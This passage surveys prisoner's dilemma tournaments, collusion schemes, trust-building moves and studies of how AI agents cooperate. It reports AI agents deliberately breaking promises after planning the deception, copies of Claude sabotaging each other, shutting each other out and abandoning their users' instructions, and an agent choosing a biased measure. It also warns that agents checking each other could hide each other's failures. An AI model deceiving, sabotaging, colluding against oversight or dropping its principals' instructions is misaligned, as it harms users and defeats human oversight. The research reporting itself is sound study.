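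Accounts differ on how many programs the Southampton team entered. The news report *New Tack Wins Prisoner's Dilemma* gives 60 in a field of 223, and Glynatsi and Knight give 60 in a field of 233. The team's own paper, *Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament* (Rogers, Dash and colleagues, 2007), describes four groups of 28 programs, or 112 in total. Slany and Kienreich, who were rival entrants, also counted 112 out of 223 in *On some winning strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*. These figures are more likely to be right, and they mean that Southampton supplied just over half the field.

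Each group had a leader and accomplices. Every program began a game with a fixed sequence of moves and compared the opponent's opening with the sequences it knew. An accomplice that recognized its leader cooperated for the rest of the game while the leader defected, so the leader earned 5 points a round and the accomplice nothing. Accomplices cooperated with each other but always defected against outsiders, which held the outsiders to about 1 point a round.

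| Place | Program | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | StarSN (Southampton) | 117,057 |
| 2 | StarS (Southampton) | 110,611 |
| 3 | StarSL (Southampton) | 110,511 |
| 4 | Grim trigger | 100,611 |
| 5 | OmegaTitForTat (Slany and Kienreich) | 100,604 |

The winning leader played tit for tat against everyone outside its own team and came first because other programs on its team helped it, although Lewis quotes a team member, Nick Jennings, saying that their solution beat tit for tat.

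The accomplices also changed how the outsiders ranked. Grim trigger did poorly for a nice program in 1980, but it came fourth here because it stopped cooperating after one defection, and more than half the field would never cooperate with it. OmegaTitForTat, which plays tit for tat but tries to repair feuds, lost points by offering cooperation to accomplices. Slany and Kienreich also report that grim trigger played 0.92 percent more rounds, enough to account for its 7-point lead.

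The scheme wasn't new. Slany had entered one in a tournament in 1988, and the French researchers Delahaye and Mathieu described "master" and "slave" programs in the 1990s. The game let players leave early, and the slaves defected for the first fifty rounds, so most opponents left and only the master stayed to collect points.

### How programs recognize each other

The opening signal has to be long enough that outsiders rarely match it by chance, but a longer signal leaves the leader fewer moves for exploiting an accomplice. Rogers and colleagues found that about seven moves worked best without noise. Noise makes long signals worse, because a single wrong move can stop two teammates from recognizing each other. If one move in ten goes wrong, two programs exchange plain seven-move signals correctly only 23 percent of the time.

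Southampton's solution was an error-correcting code, a technique from communications engineering that adds extra symbols to a message so that the receiver can repair a few mistakes. The table shows how well three signals work with 10 percent noise.

| Signal | Moves used | Chance of telling an outsider from a teammate | Chance that teammates recognize each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 3 | 75% | 53% |
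| Code that corrects 1 error | 7 | 88% | 72% |
| Code that corrects 3 errors | 15 | 94% | 89% |

The team used the seven-move code in 2004 and the fifteen-move code in 2005. Each program also kept checking that its supposed teammate behaved as expected, to guard against impostors. Programs that could read each other's source code would need no opening signal.

### What a score means when entrants have accomplices

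Slany and Kienreich had planned a much larger collusion. They submitted a program called Emperor with more than 11,000 numbered clones, of which the organizers admitted one. Their own best colluder, ADEPT, came sixth with 96,291 points. They then calculated that with 100 more accomplices it would have scored 196,291 to StarSN's 137,057, because in a 200-round game each extra accomplice gives its leader about 1,000 points and every other player about 200.

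By the same arithmetic, 26 accomplices would have been enough, because each one closes 800 points of the gap. ADEPT would not have had to play any better, and enough accomplices can overcome any lead that a better strategy builds up. The ranking in such a field depends mostly on how many programs are helping each leader.

The sacrifice lowers the team's total score, since a leader and an accomplice earn 5 points a round between them, while two cooperators earn 6. It works only because the organizers rank individuals and the team cares about its best member. If the organizers ranked teams by average score, the leader would do better to cooperate too.

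An evolving population also works against the scheme, at least without noise. *Collective Strategies with a Master-slave Mechanism Dominate in Spatial Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2018) explains that the accomplices score so badly that they soon die out, leaving the leaders with nobody to exploit.

With noise, even the accomplices can outscore strategies outside their team. Rogers and colleagues put a leader and four accomplices into a field of 18 other strategies with 10 percent noise. The leader averaged 2.57 points a round and the accomplices about 2.29, while the best outsider, Gradual, averaged 2.22 and tit for tat 2.10. Accidental defections greatly lower reciprocators' scores, but teammates who have recognized each other can ignore them. A member of the team won 96 percent of the time in a round robin and 94 percent in an evolving population. The team's advantage comes from cooperation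 among its members as well as from sacrifice. Rogers and colleagues compare it to kin selection in biology, in which animals help their relatives.

For 2005 the organizers capped entries at 20 per institution. Many more researchers then entered teams, and in the league without noise, members of different teams took three of the top four places. Slany and Kienreich's leader strategy won that league with the help of 20 accomplices. Southampton won the noisy league again, 5 percent ahead of its best rival.

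A cap, or a ranking by team, works only if the organizers know which programs belong together. In 2004 Slany and Kienreich had also sent in colluding programs from an invented Romanian student, Constantin Ionescu, with typing errors in the email to make it look authentic, and nobody noticed. They prove that no general method can decide whether a set of programs is colluding. Programs can also appear to collude when they are not. In the 2005 league for single entries, two of the lowest-scoring programs kept cooperating while the winner, APavlov, defected against them. Slany and Kienreich suspected collusion until they found that the same two programs also gave in to their own OmegaTitForTat, which they knew had no colluding partners in that league.

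## Trust-building moves

Southampton's programs could recognize each other because one team had written them all and chosen their opening signals in advance. Two strangers who would both like to cooperate have no agreed signal, and each has to allow for the chance that the other is an exploiter. A trust-building move loses the mover points if the other player doesn't return it, so that player can infer something about the mover's intentions. The simplest is to cooperate in the first round.

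### What opening with cooperation is worth

Suppose a game lasts n rounds, and the partner plays tit for tat with probability p and otherwise always defects. The table gives a player's total score, with the ten-round total in parentheses.

| | Partner plays tit for tat | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player plays tit for tat | 3n (30) | n − 1 (9) |
| Player always defects | n + 4 (14) | n (10) |

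Compared with always defecting, tit for tat gains 2n − 4 points if the partner reciprocates and loses 1 point if not. It does better on average when

p(2n − 4) > 1 − p, which simplifies to p > 1/(2n − 3).

The threshold is 1/17, or about 6 percent, for ten rounds. It rises to 14 percent for five rounds and 33 percent for three, and falls to 1/397, or about 0.25 percent, for 200.

These figures overstate the value of the first move, because a player has other choices besides tit for tat and permanent defection. A cautious player could defect in round 1 and watch what the partner does. If the partner cooperated, the player cooperates in rounds 2 and 3 to make up for the defection, then plays tit for tat. Against a tit-for-tat partner, this earns 29 points over ten rounds, one fewer than cooperating from the start. Against a defector, it earns 10, one more than tit for tat. If those are the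 only two kinds of partner, opening with cooperation beats the cautious plan only when p is above one half.

The main reason to open with cooperation is that some partners never forgive a defection. Against grim trigger, a cautious player who opens with defection gets 12 points instead of 30. If one partner in twenty plays grim trigger, opening with cooperation is better unless more than about 92 percent of partners always defect.

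### Promises, apologies and peace offers

Opening with cooperation is a trust-building move, but it is weak evidence of a player's intentions, because patient exploiters such as Tranquilizer do it too. An exploiter gives up 2 points each time it cooperates with a cooperating partner instead of defecting, but it may win them back later.

A bare promise to cooperate is not a trust-building move, because it costs nothing and a player who plans to defect can make it too. But a promise can sometimes be credible if other people bear a cost. *Costly Adjustments, Markets and International Reassurance* analyzes two leaders who must each show that they won't back out of a deal. If businesses under intense competition make expensive adjustments because they expect the deal to go through, a leader who intends to cooperate can show it just by saying so.

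A verbal apology requires no sacrifice, but a player can also apologize through its moves. After an accidental defection, contrite tit for tat cooperates while its partner retaliates, earning 0 points in that round instead of the 1 it would have earned by defecting. How strongly this signals good faith depends on whether the partner does retaliate. Defecting once and then accepting the retaliation earns slightly less against tit for tat than steady cooperation, but tit for two tats doesn't retaliate against a single defection, so an exploiter can profit by alternating defection and cooperation indefinitely.

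When two players keep defecting, neither can tell whether the other always defects or is playing tit for tat and only retaliating, because both strategies produce the same moves. A player can find out by cooperating. Either opponent will defect in that round, since tit for tat is still copying the previous defection, so the player gets the lowest payoff. In the next round, a tit-for-tat opponent will cooperate, and the player has to cooperate again to restore mutual cooperation.

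Say n rounds remain. If the partner plays tit for tat, cooperating twice and then copying the partner gains 2n − 3 points over continued defection. If the partner always defects, it loses 2 points. The attempt is worthwhile when

p(2n − 3) > 2(1 − p), which simplifies to p > 2/(2n − 1).

With ten rounds left, the threshold is about 11 percent, nearly twice the threshold for cooperating at the start. Unlike tit for tat, Gradual makes this offer, following each punishment with two cooperative moves.

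### Announced concessions

In 1962 the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way for hostile countries to build trust, which he called Graduated and Reciprocated Initiatives in Tension-Reduction (GRIT). As *Escalation or Reconciliation for Ukraine* (2022) summarizes it, one side announces small conciliatory moves and then makes them without waiting for a deal. If the other side responds in kind, the moves get larger.

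Announcing a friendly move in advance matters because a rival in the middle of a conflict might take a single unannounced one for a mistake or a trick. A move that matches an earlier announcement is harder to dismiss, and a series of them gives the rival a record to check. Keeping the moves small limits the loss if the rival takes advantage.

GRIT can include retaliation as well as conciliation. Lindskold and Collins (1978), in *Inducing Cooperation by Groups and Individuals*, built a version for a 30-round prisoner's dilemma that combined a general statement of intent, an announcement of each choice and some retaliation against exploitation. An experiment on promises suggests why the retaliation is useful. Participants first exchanged penalties with a programmed opponent, which then sent them a series of honest promises to cooperate. Those whose penalties the opponent had matched equally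 cooperated most at first, but the difference faded. The researchers thought this was because the opponent kept its promises even when participants exploited them.

Laboratory evidence gives GRIT some support, but a 30-round game for small stakes leaves out much of what makes concessions hard for governments. A leader whose concession is not returned also has to answer to people at home who opposed it.

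### Starting small

Starting with small stakes also reduces how much trust a player needs. If the payoffs in the first of ten rounds are a tenth of their usual size, tit for tat earns more on average than permanent defection when the chance that the partner reciprocates is above one in 179. With the usual payoffs in every round, that chance must be above one in 17.

In *Development of cooperative relationships through increasing investment*, Roberts and Sherratt (1998) proposed a strategy called "raise the stakes". It starts with a minimal investment and invests a little more each time the partner matches or exceeds its last contribution. Cooperation emerged in their simulations even though some competing strategies cheated. According to a reply in *Nature* the following year, the strategy itself evolves into a defector, so its success may depend on which variants can arise.

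People do seem to build trust by gradually giving more. In *The development of cooperative relationships*, participants chose how much money to give a partner, and the experimenters doubled each donation. Donations rose from round to round, whether the partner was a stooge who always gave the same amount back or was free to choose. Participants also tended to match changes in what their partner gave. Vampire bats may do something similar. When researchers put unfamiliar bats together, pairs that came to share food had usually groomed each other more and more beforehand, and grooming is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a meal.

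The economist Joel Watson studied partners who choose together how much to put at risk, when neither knows whether the other will betray the partnership. In *Starting Small and Commitment*, the best arrangements for the two players generally start small and grow. Players who intend to betray the partnership reveal themselves quickly, and well-meaning players can cooperate however pessimistic they are at the start. Watson's earlier *Starting small and renegotiation* (1999) imposes a strong condition on what partners would agree to if they could revise their plans partway through. The arrangement that meets this condition also starts small, but it takes longer to tell the two types of player apart.

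### How costly a signal has to be

When players start small to build trust, an exploiter can easily cooperate while little is at stake and defect when the stakes rise. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, found that costly signals can still work if trustworthy players are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation.

Kydd's trustworthy players prefer mutual cooperation to exploiting a cooperator, so they are not in a prisoner's dilemma, while untrustworthy players would rather exploit. Repetition can also make players prefer mutual cooperation. In the ten-round table above, a player facing tit for tat gets 30 points by reciprocating and 14 by always defecting.

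The players meet twice, and the payoffs in the first meeting are α times those in the second. Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested this model in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, with payoffs in points worth about 33 cents each.

| Outcome | Trustworthy player | Untrustworthy player |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 2 |
| Player defects against a cooperator | 2 | 3 |
| Both defect | 1 | 1 |
| Player cooperates with a defector | 0 | 0 |

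Let t be the chance that the other player is trustworthy, and suppose that trustworthy players will cooperate in the second meeting only with someone who cooperated in the first. An untrustworthy player who cooperates in the first meeting gives up α points, whatever the partner does. In return, there is a probability t of deceiving a trustworthy partner and earning 3 points instead of 1 in the second meeting. The deception doesn't pay when

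α > 2t.

A trustworthy player who cooperates in the first meeting gains α if the partner does the same and loses α otherwise. With probability t, it also earns 2 extra points in the second meeting. Cooperating is worthwhile when

tα + 2t > (1 − t)α, which simplifies to α < 2t/(1 − 2t) if t is below one half.

For t = 1/3, cooperation is a reliable signal when the first meeting's stakes are between two-thirds of the second's and twice the second's. If the stakes are lower, untrustworthy players cooperate too, and if they are higher, even trustworthy players are too afraid of being exploited to cooperate. For t = 1/10, the range shrinks to between 0.20 and 0.25 times the second's stakes. It never disappears, so Kydd concluded that trustworthy players can always reassure each other, however suspicious they are. But players who hardly trust each other have to choose the stakes very precisely.

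Yoder and Haynes ran the game with 321 people, almost all undergraduates. They told each player the chance that the partner was trustworthy (1/3, 1/2 or 2/3) and varied the first-round stakes from 0.2 to 2. The model correctly predicted the direction of the effects. Trustworthy players made up less than 60 percent of first-round cooperators at the lowest stakes and nearly 85 percent at the highest. Pairs of trustworthy players were most likely to end up cooperating at intermediate stakes.

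Players cooperated much less than the model predicted. Trustworthy pairs should always have cooperated in the second round under 14 of the 18 combinations of stakes and trust, but when initial trust was low, 60 to 80 percent of such pairs failed to cooperate even at intermediate stakes. This could lend some support to offensive realists, who hold that states must assume the worst about each other. The experiment was a fairly easy test for the model, since players knew the exact payoffs and probabilities, and governments know neither.

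### Promises between AI agents

Game theorists call free messages that don't bind the speaker "cheap talk". These messages can still be informative if the players' interests partly overlap, and small stakes also help. *Starting small to communicate* (2020) models a sender who advises a receiver without knowing how far their interests conflict. If the conflict could be large, the players have to begin with low stakes and raise them over time.

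Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, measured how often AI language models keep non-binding promises. They had a group of five agents play six games for ten rounds. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, announced its intended action to the others and then chose what to do. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

| Model | Lowest rate of broken promises | Highest rate of broken promises |
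|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 15.3% | 96.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.2% | 98.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 61.9% |

How often agents broke promises depended heavily on the game, so none of the models was simply honest or dishonest. In the games where agents broke the most promises, their private plans described the deception beforehand over 90 percent of the time. These plans are text that a model writes and may not reflect how it actually reaches a decision. In some games the agents became more honest as they saw the results. In a game about splitting a restaurant bill, every Claude agent broke its promise in the first round, but only 6 percent did in the second.

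Some broken promises hurt no one. In the restaurant game, each player does better by ordering the expensive meal, but they all do better if everyone orders the cheap one. Llama agents announced the expensive meal but ordered the cheap one, and almost always earned the cooperative payoff of 3. GPT agents broke their promises about as often, but they all ordered the expensive meal and earned 2 each.

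Mixing models caused serious harm. Llama agents tended to treat announcements as commitments, while GPT and Claude agents did not. One Llama agent among four Claude agents averaged 0.02 points a round, while the Claude agents averaged 2.62, and the gap lasted all ten rounds. Letting the Llama agent speak last, after hearing the others, made its result slightly worse. When GPT and Claude agents played together, they soon began to announce truthfully that they would order the expensive meal. Their ratings of each other's trustworthiness rose from about 1.3 to 4 on a five-point scale, though they still defected every round.

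Talking does not reliably increase cooperation either. In *When Numbers Start Talking*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026) ran 26,880 games between agents, built on four models, that exchanged messages in English, messages made only of numbers, or no messages. Messages changed the payoffs in most cases but in no predictable direction. Meaningful messages tended to reduce cooperation when at least one agent had instructions to be selfish.

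### Warmth in negotiations

A friendly manner also requires no sacrifice, but it can help AI agents reach deals. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition modeled on Axelrod's tournaments. Participants from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for AI negotiators, which bargained over prices, rental contracts and job offers in 180,098 negotiations. Another AI model rated the instructions for warmth and dominance.

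Warm agents earned more, created more value for both sides and left their counterparts more satisfied. Their advantage came from reaching more deals, though they earned less from each one. Dominant agents got better terms but more often failed to reach an agreement. Tit for tat won Axelrod's tournaments in much the same way, by cooperating with many partners without outscoring any of them.

Vaccaro and colleagues see strong support here for Axelrod's finding that nice programs do well, but the parallel is looser than they suggest. Axelrod's niceness describes what a program does, whereas an agent can talk warmly and still bargain hard. MIT Sloan (2026), in its announcement of the study, gives the example of "Therapist 2.0", whose instructions put building rapport first but also told it to use what it learned to extract every bit of value. It did well on every measure. Other agents often walked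 away from "The Art of the Deal", an agent instructed to win by ruthless tactics. Each negotiation was also a single encounter, so no counterpart could later punish a warm agent for taking advantage of it.

### Reading the other player's code

Computer programs, unlike people, can show each other exactly how they will decide. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term "program equilibrium" for games in which each player submits a program that can read the other's code before choosing a move. Two programs are in equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

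The simplest cooperative program, CliqueBot, cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, both cooperate, and if one player switches to any other program, CliqueBot defects against it. This works even in a single round, where players have no later chance to retaliate. However, one extra space in either copy's code makes both programs defect.

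A more flexible program, often called FairBot, looks for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates only if it finds one. No program can exploit it as long as the proof system proves only true statements. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each seems to be waiting for a proof about the other. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. By this theorem, a system that can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" can also prove the statement itself. Take the statement "both FairBots cooperate". If a proof of it existed, both programs would find the proof and cooperate, so the statement would be true. The system can carry out this reasoning, so by Löb's theorem it can prove the statement. Both programs find that proof and cooperate. Later work showed that this also holds for programs that can only search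 for proofs up to a certain length, if the limit is high enough.

Programs can also predict each other by simulation, but if each ran the other, neither would ever finish. One proposal is to cooperate outright with a small probability ε and otherwise run the other program and copy its move. Two such programs eventually stop and cooperate, and a program that defects exploits this strategy only with probability ε. With the usual payoffs, no opponent gains by defecting as long as ε is at most 1/3. The same limit applies to generous tit for tat, since both strategies leave a fixed share of defections unpunished.

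Real agents usually know less than this about each other. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) gave programs partial information about their opponents and varied how much. More transparency generally sustained more cooperation. Every simulated population reached full cooperation at or above a certain level of transparency, and none did below it. Programs that required stronger evidence before cooperating needed more transparency. The result comes from a library of eight small programs, and the researchers say that much work remains before the theory applies to large neural networks. They also don't recommend transparency for its own sake, because if developers use some AI agents to check others, the agents could cooperate by hiding each other's failures.

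Language models may offer a rougher way to read other players' programs. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses them as approximate interpreters, which avoids formal proofs but loses their guarantees.

Inspection builds trust only if each side can inspect the other. One agent in the negotiation competition tricked its counterparts into revealing their private bargaining positions. It captured more value than any other agent but ranked in the bottom 4 percent for counterpart satisfaction.

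### Truces between AI agents

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports an experiment in which agents had to build trust after a conflict had started. Three copies of the same Claude model each had instructions to rewrite the same software in a different programming language. None knew at first that the others existed. They all quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and began to sabotage each other's work and protect their own.

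Anthropic ran this 120 times with each model, for up to four hours. Some runs ended when one agent shut the others out, some when all but one gave up, and some in a truce. With the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended by force or never settled. With Mythos 5, 98 percent ended in a truce, though in some of these one agent first won by force and then reversed what it had done. Anthropic concludes that greater ability doesn't by itself make agents better at resolving conflicts, since more capable models can also use force more quickly.

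In many of the truces, agents recognized that the others were following conflicting instructions and were not hostile. They left written apologies, removed what they had used against each other, explained the conflict and asked a person to step in. Apologizing put the agents at no risk, but removing their defenses left them exposed if the others kept fighting, so the removal counts as a trust-building move.

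Several groups of Mythos 5 agents settled the matter by agreeing to keep whichever version of the software performed best in a contest. The contests weren't entirely impartial, since one agent looked for a measure that would seem neutral but probably favor its own language. The losers accepted the result and dropped the instructions their users had given them.

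## AI programs as players

The Claude agents that settled their conflicts with a truce had finished training before they met. Other programs learn while they play, and when two of them learn only by playing each other, they usually end up defecting.

### How two learners end up defecting

A simple program can keep an average of what each move has earned, usually playing the move with the higher average and occasionally the other one. When two such programs play each other, both move more or less at random at first. With Axelrod's payoffs, defecting against a partner that cooperates half the time earns 3 points a round and cooperating earns 1.5, so both programs begin to defect more. Once each cooperates only one time in ten, defecting earns 1.4 points and cooperating 0.3. In the end both defect almost all the time for about 1 point a round, and a program that cooperates alone gets 0.

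Two learning programs would each earn 3 points if both cooperated, but neither can discover this by itself. Cooperating raises a program's score only if its partner responds to it, and a partner that is still learning to defect doesn't. A memory of the previous round would let the programs play tit for tat, but neither gains anything by reciprocating until the other does too. Drawing on earlier research, including a 1996 study by Sandholm and Crites, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also conclude in *CoopEval* that independent learners tend to converge on whatever scores highest in a single round.

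Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, work out exactly when a learner gains by cooperating more. Their players respond only to the partner's last move. Let p be the chance that a player cooperates after its partner cooperated, and q the chance after its partner defected. The difference, r = p − q, measures how strongly the player reciprocates. It is 1 for tit for tat and 0 for both always cooperate and always defect. In the donation game, one more act of cooperation costs the player c and makes the partner cooperate r more times on average, each worth b to the player. Cooperating more therefore pays when

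br > c, or r > c/b, where r belongs to the partner.

Players with random strategies have an average r of zero, so at first, learning pushes them toward defection. Wolfe and Plotkin simulated 2,500 learners, each of which repeatedly adjusted its strategy a little in whatever direction most improved its own average payoff. The cost of cooperating was half the benefit. The learners ended up always defecting when they all learned at the same speed, but playing generous tit for tat when some learned much faster than others.

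In both populations the learners first stopped forgiving defections. The outcome then depended on how many of them still answered cooperation with cooperation. Slow learners still did, and enough of them remained in the mixed population to make cooperation beneficial again. The players there moved to tit for tat and then became more forgiving, since a learner gains by cooperating more as long as its partners' r is above c/b. They stopped at forgiving about half of all defections, where r equals c/b, which is also the most a player can safely forgive in this game.

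Cooperation in the mixed population could also recover from a disturbance, which Wolfe and Plotkin prove is impossible when everyone learns at the same speed. The result requires a population, though, and they cite earlier work in which two such learners playing only each other typically fail to cooperate fully.

### Taking the partner's learning into account

A learner gains by cooperating more when its partner's reciprocity, r, exceeds c/b. The learner's own r doesn't enter this condition, so a learner that treats its partner as fixed has no reason to become a better reciprocator. But its own r determines what the partner learns next, because the partner gains by cooperating more when that r is above c/b.

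In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2018), Foerster and colleagues had each program estimate, before changing its strategy, how the change would affect its partner's next adjustment. Defecting may earn more now, but it also teaches the partner to defect, so the program weighs that future loss against the immediate gain.

A later comparison, *Inducing Cooperative behaviour in Sequential-Social dilemmas through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), used payoffs of −1 a round for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. Ordinary selfish learners finished at −2.0. Learners using Foerster's method also defected at first, then moved toward cooperation with occasional defections and finished at −1.2. Learners trained with an added preference for the status quo reached −1.0.

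Selfish learners can also cooperate if they learn by playing copies of themselves. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque and colleagues, 2023) proves that a standard learning method can then arrive at win-stay, lose-shift. Both copies share one set of estimates, so if mutual defection earns less than they estimated, both can switch to cooperation in the same round, and neither has to try it alone. They can also end up always defecting. The drawback is that companies' pricing programs could learn to collude in the same way and keep prices high.

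### Seven tournaments with language models

These learners adjust their strategies over thousands of steps, whereas a language model in a tournament usually doesn't adjust between games. It reads the rules and the history of the game in its prompt and writes its next move, relying on what it learned from text during training.

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, entered large language models in seven evolutionary tournaments. Six of them had 24 players, two copies each of twelve strategies: ten classic programs, a model from OpenAI and a Gemini model from Google. The classic programs included tit for tat, grim trigger, Gradual and a "Bayesian" program that estimates which of four simple strategies its partner is playing and chooses the best reply. Each player played every other, for 276 matches. The payoffs were Axelrod's and, as in his ecological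 run, strategies then gained or lost copies according to their average scores, for five phases.

The researchers mainly varied the chance that a match would end after each round, and they told the models what it was. The chance was 10, 25 or 75 percent, so w, the chance of another round, was 0.9, 0.75 or 0.25. In one tournament they kept putting a random player back into the population. The last tournament had 20 players, made up of four copies of the Bayesian program, four of a random player, and four of a model from each of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

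| Models | Chance of ending | Gemini cooperated | OpenAI cooperated | Gemini copies at the end | OpenAI copies at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 10% | 63.1% | 80.9% | 2 | 2 |
| Older | 25% | 47.3% | 80.2% | 2 | 2 |
| Newer | 10% | 85.2% | 87.6% | 2 | 3 |
| Newer | 25% | 76.8% | 87.1% | 2 | 2 |
| Newer | 75% | 2.2% | 95.7% | 16 | 0 |
| Newer, random player put back | 10% | 84.4% | 87.3% | 3 | 2 |
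| Newer, with Anthropic's model | 10% | 92.5% | 95.7% | 6 (from 4) | 3 (from 4) |

When matches were long, the models were competitive but didn't win. Win-stay, lose-shift did best against the older models, with six copies, and the Bayesian program did best against the newer ones, with seven. Tit for tat never had more than three copies.

Results were very different in the tournament where each round had a 75 percent chance of being the last. Matches lasted 1.33 rounds on average, and at that length permanent defection earns an average of 5.33 points even against tit for tat, while steady cooperation earns 4. Gemini defected almost every time. OpenAI's model never defected first. Only five of its 194 decisions were defections, and it had died out by the third phase.

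Gemini averaged 2.207 points a move over the whole tournament, only slightly more than the OpenAI model's 2.171. Payne and Alloui-Cros explain that growth depended on beating the population's average in each phase. OpenAI's model also played only in the first two phases, when there were still cooperators, whereas Gemini's average includes later phases in which it had hardly anyone left to exploit. Gemini won the tournament, with 16 copies in the final population alongside eight of suspicious tit for tat, which also opens with a defection, but by then almost every player was earning 1 point a move.

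Payne and Alloui-Cros also calculated each model's four probabilities of cooperating, after CC, CD, DC and DD. In the tournament with all three companies' models, they were:

| Player | CC | CD | DC | DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| OpenAI's GPT-4o mini | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Tit for tat, for comparison | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

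None of the models played tit for tat. Gemini came closer to grim trigger, since it rarely went back to cooperating after a defection by either side. Claude was the most forgiving and ended with five copies, while the OpenAI model had three. Payne and Alloui-Cros think Gemini cooperated more in this tournament because it recognized that its opponents could reciprocate. A simpler explanation is that a player that almost always continues mutual cooperation will cooperate more in a field with fewer defectors, even if its strategy hasn't changed.

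The researchers ran each tournament only once, and newer versions have replaced all five models. The populations were also so small that a strategy with two copies generally needed a score about 12 percent above average to gain a third. The tournament in which no strategy gained or lost a copy may therefore reflect rounding more than balance. The collapse in the 75 percent tournament is too large for rounding to explain, although a second run could have gone differently.

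### The same model, different results

Other researchers have reached quite different conclusions about how cooperative language models are, sometimes about the same model.

In *Nicer Than Humans* (2024), Fontana, Pierri and Aiello tested Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 against opponents that defected randomly at various rates. None of the models tended to defect first. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 were more cooperative than people usually are and forgave readily when the opponent defected in fewer than 30 percent of rounds. Llama 3 exploited any opponent that didn't always cooperate. The best reply to a random opponent is to defect every time, so Llama 3 played better than the other two models.

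In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had models play each other, simple strategies and people. The models did particularly well in self-interested games such as the prisoner's dilemma, and less well in games that required the two players to coordinate. This doesn't contradict the result for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, because scoring well is not the same as cooperating often.

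Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, entered language models in a tournament against 240 classic strategies. They report that the models matched or beat the best of these strategies while being nice, provocable and generous. Their evidence is weak because they measured wins and the difference in score between the two players, and tit for tat never comes out ahead on either. Some of their numbers are also inconsistent. They report that the best model averaged a payoff of 4.25 against fixed strategies while cooperating on 81.4 percent of moves, but with the payoffs they describe, a player who cooperates that often can earn at most 3.37 a round.

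The widest comparison is *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), which tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. Ten of the games were about cooperation, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma. Most games lasted ten rounds, and the models were told this. The models performed about as well as one another at competing and coordinating, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 to 71.5 percent.

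| Model | Overall | Round 1 | Round 10 | After the partner cooperated | After the partner defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 99–100% | 56.9% | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2% | 86.9% | 0.0% | 77.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | below 2.7% | below 2.7% | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Gemini 3 Pro cooperated until the last round, when its partner could no longer retaliate, and then defected every time. A player who reasons backward from the last round might do the same if it expected its partner to reciprocate until then. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in more than half of last rounds. Affonso suggests that its training made cooperation a goal in itself, but he can't rule out that the model didn't apply backward reasoning. Meta's LLaMA 3.3 cooperated 14.3 percent of the time after its partner cooperated and 22.2 percent after its partner defected, so a partner who wanted it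 to cooperate would do better to defect.

Cooperation also changed between versions of a model. Among Google's smaller models, it rose from 8.3 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8 percent for Gemini 3 Flash. Among OpenAI's, it fell from 50.3 percent for GPT-4o mini to 6.3 percent for GPT-5 Mini and 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano, although the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4 percent of the time. A business that replaces a model with its successor could therefore see very different behavior in negotiations.

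Sixteen mostly smaller models played each other as well as fixed strategies, while the nine leading models played only fixed strategies, once in each game. A reciprocator cooperates less when it meets more defectors, so part of the gap in overall cooperation rates between the two groups may come from their opponents. The first round is a cleaner comparison because no model has seen its partner move yet, and the differences there are just as large.

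Two of the models in Affonso's study had also played in Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments:

| Model | Payne and Alloui-Cros, 10% chance of ending | Affonso |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 87.6% | 50.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.2% | 28.5% |

The tournaments had an uncertain end, mostly nice strategies and only the prisoner's dilemma, while Affonso announced the last round and pooled several games about cooperation. Any of these differences could explain part of the gap. Results for GPT-4o also vary between studies. It cooperated 95 percent of the time in the prisoner's dilemma in Li and Shirado's *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025), but only about half the time in CoopEval.

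### What helps selfish models cooperate

Li and Shirado also found that o1, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering, cooperated much less than GPT-4o, and other researchers have found reasoning models free-riding in groups. CoopEval suggests that low cooperation is no longer confined to reasoning models. Tewolde and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, telling each model to maximize its own points. In single-round games, GPT-4o, the oldest, often cooperated, while the others almost always defected.

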